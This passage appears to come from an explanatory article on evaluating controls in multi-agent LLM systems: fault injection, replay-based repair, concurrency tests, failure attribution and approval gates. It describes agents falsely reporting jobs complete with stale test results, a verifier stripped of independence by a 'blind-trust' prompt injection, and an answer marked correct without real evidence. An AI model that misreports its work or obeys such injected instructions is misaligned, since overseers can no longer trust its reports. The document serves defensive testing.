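Calboreanu treats this as direct evidence against shared blind spots, at least on these instructions. The models missed different defects, which supports using models from more than one company. But the five defects belonged to categories that Claude had already found in the real system, and every model received a checklist that covered them. So the test could not reveal a kind of defect that all four models overlook, or that nobody had thought to put on the list.

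A person who knows the business can fill some of the gaps in such a checklist. The shop's owner may not understand the code but would probably notice that the audit omits Friday's sale.

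## Testing whether a control works

Suppose the shop's owner adds one of the missing controls, a program that runs test orders before any approval. The team completes 56% of jobs correctly over 50 jobs without the program and 66% over 50 jobs with it. The program may not have caused the improvement. If the team's true success rate is 60% with or without the program, the version with it will still score at least ten points higher in about 18% of such comparisons by chance.

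### Repair and rerun

Luck is even more misleading when somebody tests a fix on a job that has just failed, because the next attempt might have succeeded anyway. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents vary by running three multi-agent frameworks on 200 web tasks. They collected 536 failures from 600 runs. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs failed at least once when repeated. The model ran at temperature zero, which makes it pick the most likely next word and should keep variation low.

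They then compared ways of repairing the 536 failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Show the agents their failed answer and ask what went wrong | 3 | 4.3% |
| Have a separate critic review the failed answer | 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay the run and intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay the run and intervene at a step that looks suspicious | 1 | 20.1% |

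Reflection and criticism did no better than restarting. An answer could also be marked correct while the fault remained. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, and the agents never managed to extract the weather records. One restart was marked correct for answering 30%, although the agents' output showed that they had relied on general historical patterns.

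The last two methods use a replay system called SymTrace, which holds the earlier part of a run fixed:

1. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool and every reply.
2. To test a repair, it restarts the agents, checks that each request matches the record, and returns the recorded reply.
3. At the chosen step, it applies the repair and lets the models and tools run live again.

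When Luan and colleagues replayed failures without a repair, the same failure recurred 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a full rerun. Some replays didn't reproduce the failure because everything after the chosen step can still vary, and in 71% of cases there were only two or three steps to replay. The suspicious-step method combined a better choice of step with more specific advice, so the experiment can't separate their effects. All the runs used one model.

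A stricter test is to resume the run twice from the same step, once with the correction and once without it. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) did this in *MASIF* for 50 failed runs in each of seven set-ups, including these four.

| System and test | Failed runs that succeeded with no change | With a correction |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| AG2, school maths | 42.1% | 49.4% |
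| Magentic-One, research questions | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, deep web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

Most of AG2's recoveries were luck, although without the middle column the corrections would seem to work slightly better for AG2 than for MetaGPT. MetaGPT's gain is much too large to be luck, but it may overstate the value of fixing one step, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, wrote the corrections and may have supplied knowledge that the agents lacked.

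*Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) makes such experiments easier by providing 1,310 saved failed runs that others can resume from any step. The paper's repair method, which searches through possible corrections, raised the pass rate on the GAIA benchmark from 35.8% to 60.0% with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 52.1% for the best competing method. However, the comparison didn't include a plain rerun, and the method worked only on runs already known to have failed, so the pass rate couldn't fall. The shop's new control would also act on good work and might spoil it.

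### Injecting a known fault

A tester doesn't have to wait for an agent to make the mistake that a control is supposed to catch. In fault injection, the tester introduces a known fault at a chosen point and watches what happens. For the shop, three such tests might be:

| Fault | What the test program does | The control passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted handoff | It removes the price unit from the planner's message to Coder B. | The message is rejected and the error names the missing field. |
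| Stale read | It changes the pricing file after Coder B has read it. | Coder B can't save work based on the old file. |
| False claim of completion | It reports the job as finished, with test results from an older version. | The job stays open. |

The tester should also confirm that the fault took effect. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scheduled 16,200 faults in messages between agents, but 318 never took effect because the run ended first. Counting those runs would have made the systems look more robust than they were.

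*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault by rewriting prompts, altering what agents wrote, or sending messages to the wrong place.

| Where the fault occurs | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Plan | Steps that can't work; missing constraints |
| Memory | Deleted history; history compressed too far |
| Reasoning | Invented facts |
| Tool calls | Wrong tool; wrong argument; malformed argument |
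| Roles | Conflicting roles for one agent; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| Task instructions | Contradictory; vague |
| Messages | Returned to the sender; sent repeatedly; sent to unrelated agents |

Jia and colleagues' robustness score is the share of previously solved tasks that a system still solves with the fault present. MetaGPT scored above 93% on message faults because an ordinary program filters its messages and discards duplicates. It scored 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5 on unworkable plans. Another system, Table-Critic, scored at least 89% on planning faults, which Jia and colleagues attribute to a judge that sends faulty answers back for revision. But MetaGPT was writing code while Table-Critic answered questions about tables, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Running Table-Critic without this revision loop would be a better test.

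A blind-trust instruction told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's work without checking it. The system then scored 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with the stronger GPT-5, which followed the instruction more faithfully. If a verifier is independent only because of its prompt, a change to that prompt can remove its independence.

Some of the other scores are harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues ran each task once per fault, using only tasks that the system had already solved. Luan and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that some of those tasks would have failed on a second run even without a fault. The vague instructions also removed information that no agent could recover. For example, "Sort by revenue descending" became "Organize the data appropriately". A contradictory request might offer 10% off orders over $100 but cap the discount at $5. The best response is to ask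 the user what they meant, but a score for finished tasks doesn't reward that.

Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that records a run and can inject faults at the points where it records. It can delay, drop or shorten messages, make tools time out or appear missing, and imitate network errors or garbled model replies. They have tested only the delays so far. They added a one-second delay at a single point and measured amplification, the extra running time divided by the delay, on 30 programming tasks with five runs each.

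| System | Delayed model call: mean (median) | Delayed handoff: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration | 1.05 (1.04) | 1.30 (1.39) |
| ChatDev | 48.1 (13.9) | 59.2 (6.6) |

Seyedghorban and colleagues suggest that the delay cascades through ChatDev's many later steps. But it's hard to see why a one-second delay would add a minute, and ChatDev's runs vary in length anyway. The means are far above the medians, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the effect. The tool looks useful, but the experiment didn't test a control.

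### Forcing a lost update

Some faults depend on timing, and ordinary tests rarely produce them. Suppose each of the shop's two coders edits the pricing file once a day, at a random moment in an eight-hour day, and takes three minutes between reading and saving. Their edits will overlap on about 1.2% of days. A tester who simulated ten such days would have an 88% chance of seeing no lost update, in which case the missing control would seem unnecessary.

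A scripted schedule makes the overlap happen every time:

1. The test program lets Coder A read version 5 of the file, then pauses it.
2. It lets Coder B read version 5, then pauses it too.
3. It lets Coder A save the rounding correction as version 6.
4. It lets Coder B try to save a discount based on version 5.

The correction disappears unless a control makes the program reject Coder B's save. Two fixed edits can stand in for the coders, so this test needs no language model and takes about a second. Another test with live agents is still worthwhile, because Coder B might respond badly to the rejection.

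Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, used a similar schedule to force stale reads. An editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either could change it, and a stale read occurred in all 100 sessions. Khan also searched the public MAST traces and found no stale reads in the 600 that the software could parse, about half of the total. Agents read and changed the same data in few of those traces. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that concurrency explains MAST's coordination failures. The tasks behind those traces would also be nearly useless for testing a concurrency control.

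Khan then ran the same sessions with locks and with a check at the moment of saving. Both controls reduced the number of sessions with stale reads from 100 to zero, but both also discarded the reviewer's work, half the team's output, in every session. A tester who counted only stale reads would have rated either control a complete success.

In another task, three agents handled a support ticket. Stale reads occurred in 33 of 100 sessions with no control, none with locks, and three with the check. The check missed those three because it examined only saves, and in each one an agent read an old ticket and passed on its conclusion without saving anything.

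### Finding where a run went wrong

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that made a run fail, which is necessary when the fault wasn't planted deliberately. The agent that seems responsible is often not the cause. For example, if a search agent reports that it found nothing, the mistake may be an earlier agent's overly narrow query.

Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution in multi-agent systems, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive step. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* that earlier methods found that step at most 17.1% of the time, while their own reached 36.2% at best. Their method uses a statistical model, rather than rerunning the task, to estimate whether the task would have succeeded if a given agent had performed normally.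 It gives more weight to agents that matter more to the team.

Those figures are from 2025, and newer models probably do better. The 59% agreement between Claude and the human labels, mentioned under design audits, isn't directly comparable because neighbouring steps also counted as matches. There may also be no single right answer. Luan and colleagues had three people mark the earliest step worth correcting in each failure, and all three chose the same one in 74% of cases.

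Attribution is therefore weak evidence that a control removed a particular cause of failure. Fault injection avoids this problem because the tester already knows which step is wrong.

### Failures that leave no visible error

A team can also make mistakes and still succeed. Huang and colleagues looked for "implicit failures", local errors that didn't decide the outcome by themselves, in 1,828 traces. They found at least one in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. In one successful run, an agent wrote faulty tests and another agent corrected them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the labelling and put 37% of the errors in a category for trivial issues such as duplicate work. Two people who checked a sample both agreed with 64 of its 73 labels, but they also found 21 errors it had missed.

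Other mistakes cause failures without any immediate sign that something is wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this was true of 20.7% of the failures with complete records. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when a handoff never arrived, since an agent that receives nothing usually can't continue. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the evidence was missing, and their rates partly reflect this strict standard.

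They also show that a success rate can hide the benefit of a control. In one experiment, they damaged the evidence sent to a verifier while an intact copy reached the deciding agent by another route. Every run succeeded, although the verifier had accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of them. When they switched on a program that checked the evidence, the recorded bad acceptances disappeared, but the success rate stayed the same.

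### A fair comparison

A fair test changes one control and keeps everything else the same. For the shop's test-order program, that means:

- **Same model, prompts and tasks.** Each task runs with the control on and off, so that hard tasks count equally against both versions.
- **Same budget.** If the control uses extra tokens, the version without it gets the same number to spend, for example on another attempt.
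- **Repeated runs.** Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 runs of each version for an 80% chance of success. A planted fault needs far fewer, because the control faces it every time.
- **Failures counted by type.** The owner records wrong prices that got through, good work that the control blocked, and jobs that nobody finished.
- **Cost.** This includes tokens, time and any human attention.

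If no bad deployment occurs in 100 runs, the true rate of bad deployments could still be as high as about 3%.

Comparing matched runs can reveal effects that don't show up in averages. When Khan compared matched sessions, the check at the moment of saving used about 8% more tokens on one task, though it had seemed to add no cost in a comparison of averages. Locks increased the cost of handling support tickets by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

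Zhou and colleagues' test of two protections comes close to this design. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates, and it raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. The second checks evidence and fetches it again if something is missing. It raised success from 55.6% to 100% when messages were incomplete, but did not help when they were lost. Perfect scores mean less when the designers know which faults to expect, so the researchers also tested the protections' limits. When the fault also damaged the replacement evidence, none of 18 runs in the single-route team recovered. Fetching evidence only after a failed check also used two fewer web requests per healthy run than fetching it every time.

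### Which controls have had such a test

| Control | Closest to a fair test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Role boundaries | Uppala gave the same models a written rule and then a filter, and tested permitted requests as well as forbidden ones. | Whether a whole team's work improves |
| Typed interfaces | Chen and colleagues compared free text, unchecked JSON and checked rules on the same tasks. | Whether the results hold for strong models and longer jobs |
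| Control of shared state | Khan compared no control, locks and a check at saving, with 100 sessions of each per task, and reported costs. | Whether the finished work improves |
| Verifier steps | Im tested four conditions on the same 90 tasks and counted the good outcomes that the verifier spoiled. | Whether the same tokens would do more good as extra attempts |
| Approval gates | Anthropic planted a dangerous command among ordinary requests to 1,053 testers. | How much harm approval prevents in real work, and what the delays cost |

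Verifiers have had the most attention. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports that, in the best case, an added inspector agent corrected 96.4% of the errors that faulty agents made. Im's results were much less encouraging, but they came from mistakes that agents made by themselves, which may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Approval gates have the weakest evidence. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) listed gates and recovery procedures among the topics missing from research on multi-agent failures. Zhou and colleagues have since tested some forms of recovery. A gate that relies on a person is harder to test because people get tired, learn and change their habits over months, so the results of a single comparison soon go out of date.

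AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends turning known failures into tests that run automatically whenever an agent's behaviour changes. The shop's owner could do this for the lost update and the missing price unit. To test the approval gate, the owner could have a program slip a fake refund made out to the wrong customer into the queue once a month, with the payment disabled, and record whether anyone refuses it.
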